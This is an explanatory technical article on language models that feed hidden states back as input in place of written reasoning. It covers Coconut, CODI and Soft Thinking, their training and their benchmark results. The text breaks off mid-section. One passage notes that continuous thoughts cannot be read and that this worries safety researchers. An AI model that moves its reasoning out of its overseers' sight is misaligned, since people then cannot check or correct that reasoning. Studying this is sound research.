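# Language models that reason by feeding hidden states back as input

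## Why language models write out their reasoning

In continuous latent reasoning, a language model feeds a vector, a long list of numbers, back to itself where it would normally feed back a word. An ordinary language model works through a hard problem by writing an intermediate step, reading it along with all the preceding text, and then writing the next step. In continuous latent reasoning, the intermediate steps stay in the numerical form in which the network computed them, and the model returns to text for its answer. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, Coconut, which was developed at Meta. Judging the benefits and drawbacks of this change requires understanding how an ordinary model gets from one word to the next and why writing down the steps helps it.

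### From one token to the next

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own vector, the token embedding, which the model looks up in a table and combines with a code for the token's position. The result then passes through a stack of layers. In the standard design, described by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part compares the vector at each position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and takes in a weighted mixture of them. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. The layer adds both results to the vector that came in and passes the sum on.

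The vector that a position holds after a given layer is its hidden state. Without further qualification, the term means the state after the last layer, which is the one the model uses to choose its next token. The model multiplies this last hidden state, *h*, by an output matrix, *W*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. That gives one score per token. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

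probabilities for the next token = softmax(*W h*)

The model picks one token from these probabilities, often the most likely one. That token's embedding becomes the input to the first layer at the next position, and the process repeats. The last hidden state has the same length as a token embedding, which makes it possible to feed the hidden state back in place of the embedding.

### The limit on a single pass

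Within a language model's stack of layers, information can move up from one layer to the next and forward from earlier positions to later ones, but it cannot move down. Attention in layer 5 can use what layer 4 produced at any earlier position, but nothing that layer 20 produced. If each step of a computation depends on the result of the previous step, the model must compute each one in a higher layer than the last, so the number of layers limits how many such steps it can complete. A longer prompt doesn't raise this limit, because it adds parallel computation rather than layers.

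A problem from one of the standard test sets illustrates this. Stella is a zumpus, zumpuses are gorpuses, gorpuses are rompuses, rompuses are yumpuses, yumpuses are lorpuses, and lorpuses are floral. The question is whether "Stella is not floral" is true or false. (The full problem scatters these six facts among nineteen others.) To answer at once, a model has to get from Stella to "floral" in one pass through its layers. If it writes a chain of thought instead, the first pass only has to establish that Stella is a gorpus. The model writes "gorpus", and the embedding of that word enters at the first layer, so the next pass can use every layer for the much easier question of what gorpuses are. In practice a made-up noun takes several tokens, and so several passes, but this does not affect the argument. The model can continue the chain for as long as it has room to write. *Quantifying the Necessity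 of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes writing as the only way for a transformer to carry information from its later layers back to its earlier ones.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculated the limit for Gemma 3, a family of models from Google. They broke the network down into elementary operations on one or two numbers, such as an addition, and counted the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. The count is at most 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model at the longest text it accepts, and at most 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model. It grows only logarithmically with text length, which accounts for just 340 of the 11,662. These upper bounds do not translate into a number of reasoning steps, because a single step, such as looking up what a gorpus is, would take a great many elementary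 operations.

According to Li and colleagues, the depth of the network limits the number of serial computations when the model answers at once, and writing *T* tokens first raises that number to *T*. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how long the chain of written tokens has to be. One of their cases is directed graph connectivity, the task of deciding whether a set of one-way links leads from one point to another. This is Stella's problem at any size. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve it for inputs of every length if it has to answer immediately, or even if it first writes a chain that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. It can solve it with a chain that grows with the square of the input's length, at least in the slightly idealised transformer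 that their proofs assume. For single-layer networks, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a task of *k* successive look-ups takes at least *k* written tokens, unless the network becomes very large.

These theorems apply to inputs that grow without limit, not to a chain of six links, and they describe what some setting of the weights could compute, whether or not training would ever find it. A network can join neighbouring links in parallel, so that "zumpuses are gorpuses" and "gorpuses are rompuses" become "zumpuses are rompuses". It can then join the results in the same way and cover all six links in three rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that graph connectivity can be solved with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. In principle, then, a model with dozens of layers has more than enough depth to solve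 the problem about Stella.

Trained models often manage much less. *SanSi* (2026) tested models on liar chains, in which each person says that another tells the truth or lies, and the model must decide whether the last person is truthful. Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, was trained to answer in a single pass on chains of up to eight steps. Its accuracy stayed at 75% or more only on chains of up to three steps, where guessing gives 50%. The paper's own model, which can run its layers several times before it answers, reached three steps after one run, six after two and eleven after four. As the depth argument predicts, it could handle longer chains with more sequential runs. Results on school arithmetic are similar. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% with written steps and 5.2%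 after training to answer without them.

### What a single word leaves out

Writing out reasoning is slow. Hao and colleagues point out that most tokens in a written chain are there for fluency, yet the model uses nearly the same amount of computation on each one. GPT-2, the small 2019 model they used for most of their experiments, wrote 92.5 tokens on average for problems like Stella's. This took 0.85 seconds per problem, compared with 0.03 seconds when the model gave only the answer.

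Writing also loses information. In Stella's problem, she is both a zumpus and a brimpus. Suppose a model, about to write its first step, gives "zumpus" a probability of 0.55 and "brimpus" 0.40, and picks "zumpus". The first layer of the next pass receives the same embedding as it would have if the probability had been 0.99, so the embedding carries no trace of "brimpus" or of how close the choice was. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) places this loss at decoding, when the model discards whatever the hidden state represented beyond the chosen word.

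Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, estimate how much more information a hidden state can hold than a token. A token carries about 15 bits, enough to identify one entry in the vocabulary. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each holds 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as much. This estimate compares storage capacity and doesn't show how much of it a trained model uses. After the model picks a word, attention at later positions can still use what the lower layers computed at earlier ones. But no later layer can attend to the last hidden state, so the next pass gets only the chosen word from it directly.

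Coconut feeds the last hidden state directly back in as the next input. A hidden state used this way is called a continuous thought. Nobody can simply read the resulting chain of steps, which is why the technique worries safety researchers.

Three related techniques also let a model do more without writing more, and are easy to confuse with feeding hidden states back as input. Pause tokens are copies of one learned token placed between the question and the answer. They give the model extra positions to compute at, but carry no result back to the first layer. Internalised chains of thought come from training that gradually removes the written steps until the model answers directly, with no vector going back in as input. Looped models, such as the one in the liar-chain test, send a position's hidden state through the same layers again. A continuous thought instead takes up a new position, which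 later positions can attend to, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) note in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*

### The three usual test sets

Much of the evidence on continuous thoughts comes from three collections of problems. One of these, GSM8k-Aug, contains school arithmetic problems with each reasoning step written as a bare equation. In a problem of this kind, John cuts his grass to 2 inches, it grows half an inch a month, he cuts it again when it reaches 4 inches, and every cut costs $100. The task is to find how much he pays in a year. The steps are 4 − 2 = 2, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, 12 ÷ 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300.

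Problems like the one about Stella come from ProntoQA. Each problem gives a list of "is-a" facts and asks whether a statement about an individual is true or false. A single chain of six steps leads to the answer. Because the nouns are made up, a model can rely only on the facts it is given.

ProsQA uses the same sort of nouns, but Hao and colleagues built it to require planning. In one problem, the model must decide whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Tom is a lempus because he is a terpus, every terpus is a brimpus, and every brimpus is a lempus. However, Tom is also a dumpus, and the problem includes no further facts about dumpuses. Every terpus is also a fompus and every fompus is a yerpus, but the problem includes no further facts about yerpuses. A model that writes "every terpus is a fompus" has therefore made a true statement that doesn't lead to the answer.

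ProsQA includes these false branches to test whether a model can search. If there were only one continuation at each point, a model could reach the answer by following links, without searching. At a fork it has to choose, and it has to make the first choice when it is furthest from the target. ProntoQA also has some distracting facts, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe observe that ProsQA generally has more false paths. To build a problem, Hao and colleagues generate a network of one-way links, with 23 nodes and 36 links on average, in which a path runs from the named individual to the correct category and none runs to the other. The shortest path averages 3.8 links. The procedure also keeps the groups of nodes around the two starting points similar in size and shuffles the order of the two options, so that a model cannot guess the answer from group size or option order.

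Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on each set, once to answer immediately and once to write its steps first:

| Test set | Training problems | Test problems | Correct when answering at once | Correct with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k-Aug | 385,620 | 1,319 | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| ProntoQA | 9,000 | 800 | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| ProsQA | 17,886 | 500 | 76.7% | 77.5% |

Writing out the reasoning helped a lot only on arithmetic. On ProntoQA, GPT-2 did very well without writing anything, so either even a small model can follow six links in a single pass or GPT-2 found a shortcut to the answer. On ProsQA, writing out the chain raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Hao and colleagues found that the model frequently followed a path to the wrong category or invented a link that was not in the problem. Each question in the two logic sets has two possible answers, so guessing is right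 half the time.

### Looking inside a hidden state

Researchers mostly use three tools to study what a hidden state contains, since they cannot determine this from accuracy figures. One is vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, which multiplies a hidden state by the output matrix, as the model does before it picks a token, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Halfway through the problem about John's grass, the top token might be "4". The method misses anything that no single token expresses.

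A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one chosen quantity, such as the number of months between cuts, from hidden states. If the probe succeeds on problems it wasn't trained on, the hidden states carry information about that quantity. A probe can detect quantities that vocabulary projection misses, but only those that researchers train it to read.

Both tools show only correlation. A "4" in the hidden state may be a by-product that the model never uses, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe give this caveat about their own vocabulary projection results. Activation patching tests for cause. The researcher runs the model on two versions of a problem, copies a hidden state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose John's grass grows a full inch a month in the second version, so he cuts it every two months and pays $600 a year.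 The researcher takes the hidden state that seems to hold the "2" and uses it to replace the one that seems to hold the "4" in the first run. If the answer changes from $300 to $600, the first run was using that state to compute the bill. If it stays at $300, replacing that one state was not enough to change the answer, and the model may also store the number elsewhere.

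## How a hidden state becomes the next input

A Coconut model runs in two modes. In language mode, it generates text like any other language model. In latent mode, it uses the last hidden state at one position as the input at the next, without picking a token. Two special tokens mark where latent mode begins and ends. Hao and colleagues had GPT-2 use six of these fed-back hidden states, called continuous thoughts, per problem on all three test sets.

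### One problem, step by step

Suppose the problem about John's grass takes up 59 positions. Hao and colleagues insert a begin-of-thought marker at position 60. The model reads all 60 tokens in one pass, because the whole text is there from the start. Every position then has a last hidden state, but the loop uses only h₆₀, the one at the marker. Coconut copies h₆₀ unchanged into the input at position 61, where it serves as the first continuous thought. An ordinary model would instead multiply h₆₀ by the output matrix and pick a word.

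A second pass through GPT-2's twelve layers computes h₆₁, the last hidden state at position 61, which becomes the input at position 62. After six thoughts the input sequence is

[e(x₁), e(x₂), …, e(x₆₀), h₆₀, h₆₁, h₆₂, h₆₃, h₆₄, h₆₅]

where e(x₁) is the embedding of the first token. Each state sits one place to the right of the position that produced it. Attention at position 66 can still draw on the question and on the earlier thoughts, just as it could draw on earlier words. The model keeps what earlier positions computed in a cache, so each new pass has only the new position to process.

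The end-of-thought marker at position 67 is a token with an embedding like any other, and it returns the model to language mode. The model uses the last hidden state at position 67 to pick the first token of its answer, then generates the rest in the usual way. If the model has made no mistakes, the answer is 300.

The method does not define next-token probabilities during latent mode. A researcher can still project a continuous thought onto the vocabulary, but the result does not affect the run.

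A hidden state has the right length to serve as an input, but it could easily have the wrong scale. Every layer adds something to the vector, so its numbers can grow well beyond those of a token embedding. GPT-2 has a final normalisation step that rescales the vector before the output matrix. Coconut takes the state after that step, and Hao and colleagues note that this keeps it from being too large. But normalisation doesn't make the vector resemble anything the first layer has processed before, which is one reason Coconut needs training.

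### When to stop

A model that reasons in words can write a marker to end its reasoning, but a model in latent mode writes nothing, so something else must determine where the marker goes. Hao and colleagues considered either training a binary classifier to decide from each continuous thought whether to stop, or using the same number of thoughts every time. They found that both worked about equally well and chose the fixed number because it was simpler.

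A fixed count gives easy and hard problems the same amount of latent computation. The reference solutions in GSM8k-Aug have between one and eight steps, according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, and a model with six thoughts uses all six on every problem. But a fixed count is convenient for experiments because the researcher decides where the end marker goes. Hao and colleagues also placed it after one or two thoughts, which prompted the model to write the remaining steps in words.

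In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the number of latent steps can vary. The model enters latent mode by writing a marker itself. At each latent step, the system compares the next input vector with every token embedding, and latent mode ends when the closest embedding by angle is that of the exit marker. This rule needs no separate classifier, but it requires the input vectors to resemble token embeddings, which the training encourages.

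### How much depth the loop adds

Coconut feeds the whole hidden state from the last layer back to the first layer, whereas ordinary generation feeds back only the chosen token.

GPT-2 has 12 layers, so an immediate answer comes after 12 layers of sequential computation. With six continuous thoughts, the first pass processes the question and produces the first thought. Each of the next five passes takes in one thought and produces another. The seventh pass takes in the sixth thought and the end marker together, and produces the first token of the answer. The two can share a pass because the marker's embedding doesn't depend on anything the model has just computed. The seven passes add up to 84 sequential layers.

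A written chain of six tokens gives the same 84 sequential layers. In practice written chains are longer, so they provide more depth than Coconut does. On arithmetic, Hao and colleagues report an average of 25.0 generated tokens with written steps, including the answer, and 8.2 with Coconut if each continuous thought counts as a token. At 12 layers per token, that is 300 sequential layers against about 98. Many of the 300 are used to copy digits and write operators, so the comparison somewhat overstates the written chain's advantage. Still, depth alone can't justify continuous thoughts, so the case for them has to rest on speed (0.09 seconds per arithmetic problem, against 0.26 with written steps) or on each pass giving more information to the next.

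### How much one vector can carry

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so picking one conveys at most log₂ 50,257 bits, or about 15.6. Its hidden state has 768 numbers, which take up 12,288 bits at 16 bits each, almost 800 times as much. Zhu and colleagues calculated an even larger ratio in their survey for a model with longer vectors.

Both figures are upper limits, and the one for the hidden state is especially far above what a model could use. Many of those 12,288 bits record differences too small to matter. If two hidden states differ only in the last binary digit of one number, the next pass will almost certainly give the same result for both. A network can use information in a vector only if its upper layers have learned to encode it in a form that its lower layers have learned to read.

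A reasoning step may not need all of the hidden state's nominal capacity. A ProsQA problem has 23 nodes on average, so recording whether a search has reached each one takes 23 bits. That is more than a single token can convey, but less than a five-hundredth of the hidden state's nominal capacity. The loop could therefore help considerably even if a model used only a tiny part of that capacity, though it might not help at all if training never led the model to keep such a record.

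The network computes a continuous thought from the question and its own weights, without any random choice, so the thought contains no information about the problem that wasn't already in the question. But the next pass can use a result stored in the thought instead of working it out again.

The absence of randomness also has a drawback. A model that samples its words can produce several different chains of reasoning for the same question and take a majority vote over the answers. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *CODI* that their method cannot do this, because its continuous thoughts are the same every time. Coconut has the same limitation. Shen and colleagues suggest adding controlled noise to restore some variety.

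### A toy model with two tokens

The difference between feeding back a token and feeding back a hidden state is easy to see in a model with two tokens, A and B, and vectors of two numbers. A has the embedding (1, 0) and B has the embedding (0, 1). The output matrix has the same two rows, so the first number in a hidden state is the score for A and the second is the score for B.

Suppose the last hidden state is (1.0, 0.6). Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. A model that writes its reasoning and always picks the most likely token writes A and feeds back (1, 0), while Coconut feeds back the hidden state itself, (1.0, 0.6).

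Soft Thinking, a method from Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, does something in between. It computes the probabilities as usual, but instead of picking one token it averages the token embeddings, with the probabilities as weights:

0.60 × (1, 0) + 0.40 × (0, 1) = (0.60, 0.40)

Two more hidden states show what each method throws away:

| Last hidden state | Writing feeds back | Soft Thinking feeds back | Coconut feeds back |
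|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.6) | (1, 0) | (0.60, 0.40) | (1.0, 0.6) |
| (3.0, 2.6) | (1, 0) | (0.60, 0.40) | (3.0, 2.6) |
| (5.0, 0.6) | (1, 0) | (0.99, 0.01) | (5.0, 0.6) |

Writing out a token treats all three states alike. Soft Thinking distinguishes the third, in which the model is nearly certain of A, from the other two. It cannot distinguish the first from the second, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, which is 0.4 in both. With a real vocabulary, few changes to the hidden state would shift every score by the same amount, so less of the difference between states would be lost. Coconut keeps all three states distinct, though whether the extra detail helps depends on what the next pass does with it.

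### Staying among the token embeddings

In the toy model, Soft Thinking's vectors always lie on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Coconut's (1.0, 0.6) is off this line because its coordinates add up to 1.6, while those of every point on the line add up to 1. With a full vocabulary, Soft Thinking's vectors lie in the convex hull of the token embeddings, which is the set of all weighted averages of the embeddings whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

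*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) calls this limit the "span" of the token embeddings, but the span is much larger than the convex hull. It allows any weights, so it includes (1.0, 0.6), which is 1.0 times A plus 0.6 times B. The tens of thousands of embeddings in a real model normally span the entire space, so no vector can fall outside the span, even though a vector can easily fall outside the convex hull.

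Soft Thinking requires no training, and *SofT-GRPO* (2025) attributes this to the convex hull: a mixture of familiar embeddings is close enough to familiar input for the model to process it. This can only be part of the explanation, because Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that models are not trained on such mixtures and may start to repeat themselves after reading too many. They therefore add a second stopping rule. Latent mode ends when the end-of-thinking token becomes the most probable one, or when the model has given its top next token a very high probability for several steps in a row.

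It probably helps that most of the mixtures are close to the embedding of a single token. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, measured how evenly the weights were spread when QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, used Soft Thinking. The average entropy was 0.18 nats, slightly less than that of two tokens with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. Even when the second token has substantial weight, the model may make little use of it. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) reports that models mostly follow the most probable token in the mixture.

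The gains are correspondingly small. Zhang and colleagues' best result is for QwQ-32B, whose average score on four mathematics and science tests rose by 2.48 percentage points, from 83.84% to 86.32%. About two thirds of that gain comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. QwQ-32B solved 24 of them when it generated ordinary text and always chose the most likely token, and 25 with Soft Thinking.

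### Making hidden states fit the input

Methods that feed back something other than a mixture of embeddings have to deal with a possible mismatch between hidden states and token embeddings. The first layer learns to process token embeddings, while the upper layers learn to produce vectors that the output matrix can convert into token scores.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding table and its output layer. A hidden state that gives a token a high score therefore has to point roughly towards that token's embedding, so hidden states and embeddings at least share a coordinate system. Zhang and colleagues say that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters typically share the matrix and larger ones typically don't. They argue that in the larger models, raw hidden states are so poorly suited as input that the mismatch is hard to fix even with extensive retraining.

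Coconut's results on larger models are compatible with this argument but don't settle it. Continuous thoughts raised the arithmetic score from 16.5% to 34.1% for GPT-2, from 26.0% to 31.7% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2-3B, and only from 42.2% to 43.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3-8B. Hao and colleagues instead suggest that larger models' extensive training on text makes it harder to switch them to latent reasoning. They trained the Llama models for fewer rounds and with half as many continuous thoughts per reasoning step, which could also explain the smaller gains.

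CODI passes the last hidden state through a small network, made up of two trained layers and a normalisation step, and feeds the result in at the next position. Inference otherwise resembles Coconut's, including the two markers and the fixed count of six thoughts. The network can produce vectors inside or outside the convex hull. Without it, GPT-2's accuracy on arithmetic fell from 43.7% to 42.5%, or about 16 problems out of 1,319, in single runs. Shen and colleagues think the network may help the model tell continuous thoughts from words. The effect is small, but the mismatch should already be mild in GPT-2.

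Zou and colleagues use a lighter correction. Their adapter keeps the hidden state and adds a learned adjustment to it:

next input = h + W₂ σ(W₁ h)

Here W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices and σ is a simple non-linear function applied to each number. Since h itself passes through, the adapter only has to learn the difference between a hidden state and a suitable input. The adapter has about 10 million parameters in a model of 4 billion. The formula allows results outside the convex hull, but Zou and colleagues first train the adapter to reproduce the embedding of the word that would have appeared at that position, which keeps its output close to ordinary tokens.

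*A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* starts from Soft Thinking and removes the step that scores the vocabulary. A small trained projector turns the hidden state directly into the next input, so that input no longer has to be an average of embeddings. This also saves computation. For GPT-2, scoring the whole vocabulary once would take 50,257 × 768, or about 38.6 million, multiplications. Coconut and CODI also skip this scoring in latent mode, whereas Soft Thinking does it at every step.

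*SoftCoT* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the main model's weights unchanged and uses a small assistant model to produce a set of vectors for each question. A trained projection maps these vectors into the main model's input space, where they begin its chain of thought. Like CODI's vectors, they can lie outside the convex hull. But they don't carry the main model's own last-layer results back to its first layer, so the main model doesn't get the extra sequential passes that six continuous thoughts give GPT-2 in Coconut.

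## Training a model to reason in continuous thoughts

An ordinary language model learns from text that already contains the right output for every position. If a training example includes the step "4 − 2 = 2", the correct token after the equals sign is "2", and training raises its probability. Datasets contain no such target for a continuous thought, which in GPT-2 consists of 768 numbers. Researchers therefore have to train the thoughts indirectly, through the text that follows them or through a comparison with the model's hidden states when it reasons in words.

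### Replacing written steps in stages

Coconut first trains GPT-2 on complete written chains of reasoning, then replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages. At stage *k*, Hao and colleagues replace the first *k* steps of every chain with *k* × *c* continuous thoughts, where *c* is the number of thoughts per replaced step. They adapted this schedule from earlier work on internalised chains of thought.

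For arithmetic they set *c* to 2. The problem about John's grass then goes through five stages:

| Stage | Continuous thoughts | Text the model learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | 4 − 2 = 2, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, 12 ÷ 4 = 3, 100 × 3 = 300, answer 300 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, 12 ÷ 4 = 3, 100 × 3 = 300, answer 300 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 ÷ 4 = 3, 100 × 3 = 300, answer 300 |
| 3 | 6 | 100 × 3 = 300, answer 300 |
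| Final | 6 | answer 300 |

The final stage removes all remaining steps without adding thoughts, because a minority of problems have more than three steps. GPT-2 trains for six passes through the data in the initial stage and three in each later one, then stays in the final stage until it has completed 50 passes in total. The two logic datasets use one thought per step and six stages after the initial one, because their longest chains have six steps.

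Adding too many thoughts at once can make training unstable. When Hao and colleagues tried three per step on arithmetic, the loss jumped, especially when training moved to the final stage. Accuracy fell slightly and became more variable. They suggest adding thoughts one at a time and removing less text at each stage.

### What the loss rewards

The loss is the usual one for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct token, but Hao and colleagues compute it only on the text after the thoughts. At stage 1, training therefore adjusts the two thoughts that replace "4 − 2 = 2" only to make "2 ÷ 0.5 = 4" and the rest of the text more probable. Storing the result 2 in the thoughts would help, but if the model can work it out again from the question while writing the next step, the thoughts can hold something else, or nothing useful.

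The objective thus rewards predicting later text rather than compressing the deleted step. Hao and colleagues see this as an advantage because the model might find a better representation of a reasoning step than words provide. Under this objective, a continuous thought need not be an encoded version of the sentence it replaced.

Backpropagation carries the training signal to the thoughts. This algorithm works backwards from the loss and calculates how a small change in each number would affect it. It cannot work through the choice of a word, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the chosen word the same and occasionally switches it to a different one. Feeding back a hidden state involves no such jump. With two thoughts, h₁ and h₂, the effect of the first on the loss L is

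dL/dh₁ = ∂L/∂h₁ + (∂L/∂h₂)(∂h₂/∂h₁)

The first term covers how later text uses h₁ directly through attention, and the second covers how h₁ influences h₂. With six thoughts, the longest path from the loss back to the first thought runs through all the others. The curriculum probably helps because stage 1 has only two thoughts between the question and the text that provides the training signal.

In training, *n* thoughts take *n* + 1 passes, just as they do when the model is in use. The last training pass computes the loss on the remaining text.

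### Accuracy and length on GPT-2

The next table gives the accuracy that Hao and colleagues report, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Each continuous thought counts as one token.

| Training | GSM8k-Aug | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| No chain | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
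| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4% (8.2) | 52.4% (9.0) | 76.1% (14.2) |

On arithmetic, Coconut closes two thirds of the accuracy gap between answering immediately and writing out the steps, while using a third as many tokens as writing them out. On ProsQA, it scores almost 20 percentage points higher than writing out the steps. However, a model trained with the same curriculum but no continuous thoughts reached 95.5%, so the continuous thoughts may not be the cause of the improvement.

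The last row shows the effect of removing the staged training. This version of Coconut uses the same six thoughts but starts training at the final stage, so it learns only from questions and answers. On arithmetic and ProsQA, it does no better than the model without thoughts. On ProntoQA, it scores at chance, 41 points below that model.

Hao and colleagues also compared written reasoning with continuous thoughts on arithmetic, using chains with similar numbers of tokens. They trained models to skip the first one, two, three or all of the written steps. Accuracy fell quickly as the chains got shorter, but fell much less when continuous thoughts replaced the missing steps. For a small model on school arithmetic, a short latent chain was more accurate than a written chain cut to a similar length, but less accurate than the full written chain.

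### Matching hidden states before the answer

Shen and colleagues suspect that Coconut's stages cause forgetting, and that a mistake learned at one stage carries over into the next. CODI has only one stage. The same model learns two tasks together: to answer after a written chain and to answer after six continuous thoughts. The total loss has three parts:

L = α L_written + β L_latent + γ L_match

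L_written is the ordinary loss on the written chain and its answer, and L_latent is the ordinary loss on the answer after continuous thoughts. L_match compares the model's hidden states in the two tasks at the colon in "The answer is:". It averages the absolute difference between the two states over the layers. Shen and colleagues first rescale each layer so that layers with large values don't dominate the average. L_match pulls the latent task's hidden states towards those of the written task, not the reverse.

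They chose the colon because the model is about to answer there and can attend to the whole chain. They also offer a derivation in which the written chain adds a separate shift to the hidden state the model would have without it. The derivation leaves out the softmax in attention, so the output becomes a sum with one term for each earlier position, and the chain's terms can be grouped separately. In a real model, softmax makes the weights on all positions add up to a fixed total, so adding a chain changes the other terms too. The derivation therefore gives a reason to try the method but doesn't prove that it works.

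The experiments support the choice more directly. Without L_match, GPT-2's arithmetic accuracy fell from 43.7% to 24.5%, not far above the 19.1% of a model trained to answer immediately. GPT-2 trained without L_match still wrote good reasoning chains, but this skill hardly carried over to the latent task.

The written chain also has to stop one step early. In John's problem it would end with "12 ÷ 4 = 3", so the model still has to compute 100 × 3 at the colon. If the chain ended with "100 × 3 = 300", the model could copy the 300, and its hidden state would contain less of the reasoning behind the answer. Accuracy fell to 31.7% when the chain included the final step.

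Learning to write out reasoning chains also helps a model reason in latent thoughts. The latent model reached 42.2% when it learned to do both, but only 27.1% when Shen and colleagues trained a separate model beforehand to write the chains and used it only to supply hidden states. Yet CODI sets no target for any individual thought. The training signal for the first thought comes from at least six steps later, and Shen and colleagues expect this to become more of a problem with longer latent chains. Both CODI and Coconut were most accurate on arithmetic when trained with six thoughts, and their accuracy declined when trained with more.

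In tests on GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7%, against 44.1% for written chains of thought, and answered about 2.7 times as fast. When the training chains contained full sentences instead of bare equations, six continuous thoughts replaced an average of 62.1 tokens, and CODI scored 35.3%, against 34.8% for written chains.

### A replication on two models

In 2026, Dilgren and Wiegreffe repeated these comparisons on GPT-2 and on Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters:

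| Base model | Training | GSM8k-Aug | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No chain | 16.8% | 87.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-2 | Written chain | 41.6% | 99.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 33.1% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.2% | 95.1% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No chain | 30.1% | 99.8% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written chain | 59.4% | 99.6% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 35.7% | 98.8% | 97.6% |
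| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 56.0% | 93.6% | 99.0% |

CODI matches written chain-of-thought reasoning on arithmetic with GPT-2 and comes within 3.4 percentage points of it with Llama. For GPT-2, Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested the model that Shen and colleagues released, so the result confirms the earlier measurement but doesn't test whether the training can be reproduced. They trained the Llama version themselves.

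Coconut scores 8.5 points below the written chain with GPT-2 and 23.7 points below it with Llama. Other reported scores for Coconut on Llama-3.2-1B vary widely. Dilgren and Wiegreffe quote 45.3% from Shen and colleagues, while You, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy*, list 21.2% for a publicly available Coconut model, a score lower than that from answering at once. This 24-point spread for nominally the same method and model suggests that the result depends heavily on the details of training.

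CODI does worse than other methods on some benchmarks. With GPT-2, it scores 16 points lower than Coconut on ProsQA, and with Llama, it does worse on ProntoQA than a model that answers immediately.

### Sequential passes and written examples

A model that learns from a written chain of 500 tokens can process it all in one pass, because the text exists before training starts. With 500 continuous thoughts, Coconut would need 501 passes, run one after another. Backpropagation also needs the intermediate results of every pass, which takes memory. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, cite this burden as the reason that Coconut stayed at six thoughts.

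Zou and colleagues train the model with two passes, regardless of the number of latent steps. In the first pass, the model reads an ordinary written sequence, and the adapter converts the hidden states at the latent positions into input vectors. In the second, the model reads the sequence again with these vectors in place of the words at those positions. Training therefore differs from use, because the vectors in the second pass come from hidden states computed after real words, whereas in use each latent step follows other latent steps.

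Some methods train each latent vector towards the embedding of the word it replaces, which gives every continuous thought a target but forces it to resemble a word.

All these methods need written reasoning to learn from. Much of the training data in GSM8k-Aug came from GPT-4. Zou and colleagues converted 54,000 text examples, using the judgments of language models and the trained model's own uncertainty to decide which steps should become latent. In *CoLT*, Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026) work with models that take images as well as text. They warn that simply replacing text with continuous vectors easily makes the vectors meaningless and the training unstable. Their remedy includes training a second model to write out the next step from each thought, which also requires written reasoning. Such methods can shorten reasoning that has already been written out, but they offer no obvious way to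 learn to solve problems that have no good written solution.

### Giving a thought a probability

Reinforcement learning has improved written reasoning beyond what models learn by imitating examples. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. This requires attempts that differ from one another, each with a probability that training can raise or lower. Written chains of reasoning meet both conditions because the model samples each token from a probability distribution. A chain's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

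Coconut's thoughts meet neither condition, because the model computes them without any random choice.

Butt and colleagues solve this by adding random noise to Soft Thinking. At each step, the method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the average of token embeddings, *m*, and feeds back the result, *z*. The log-probability of *z* depends on how far it lies from the average:

log p(z) = −‖z − m‖² / (2σ²) + constant

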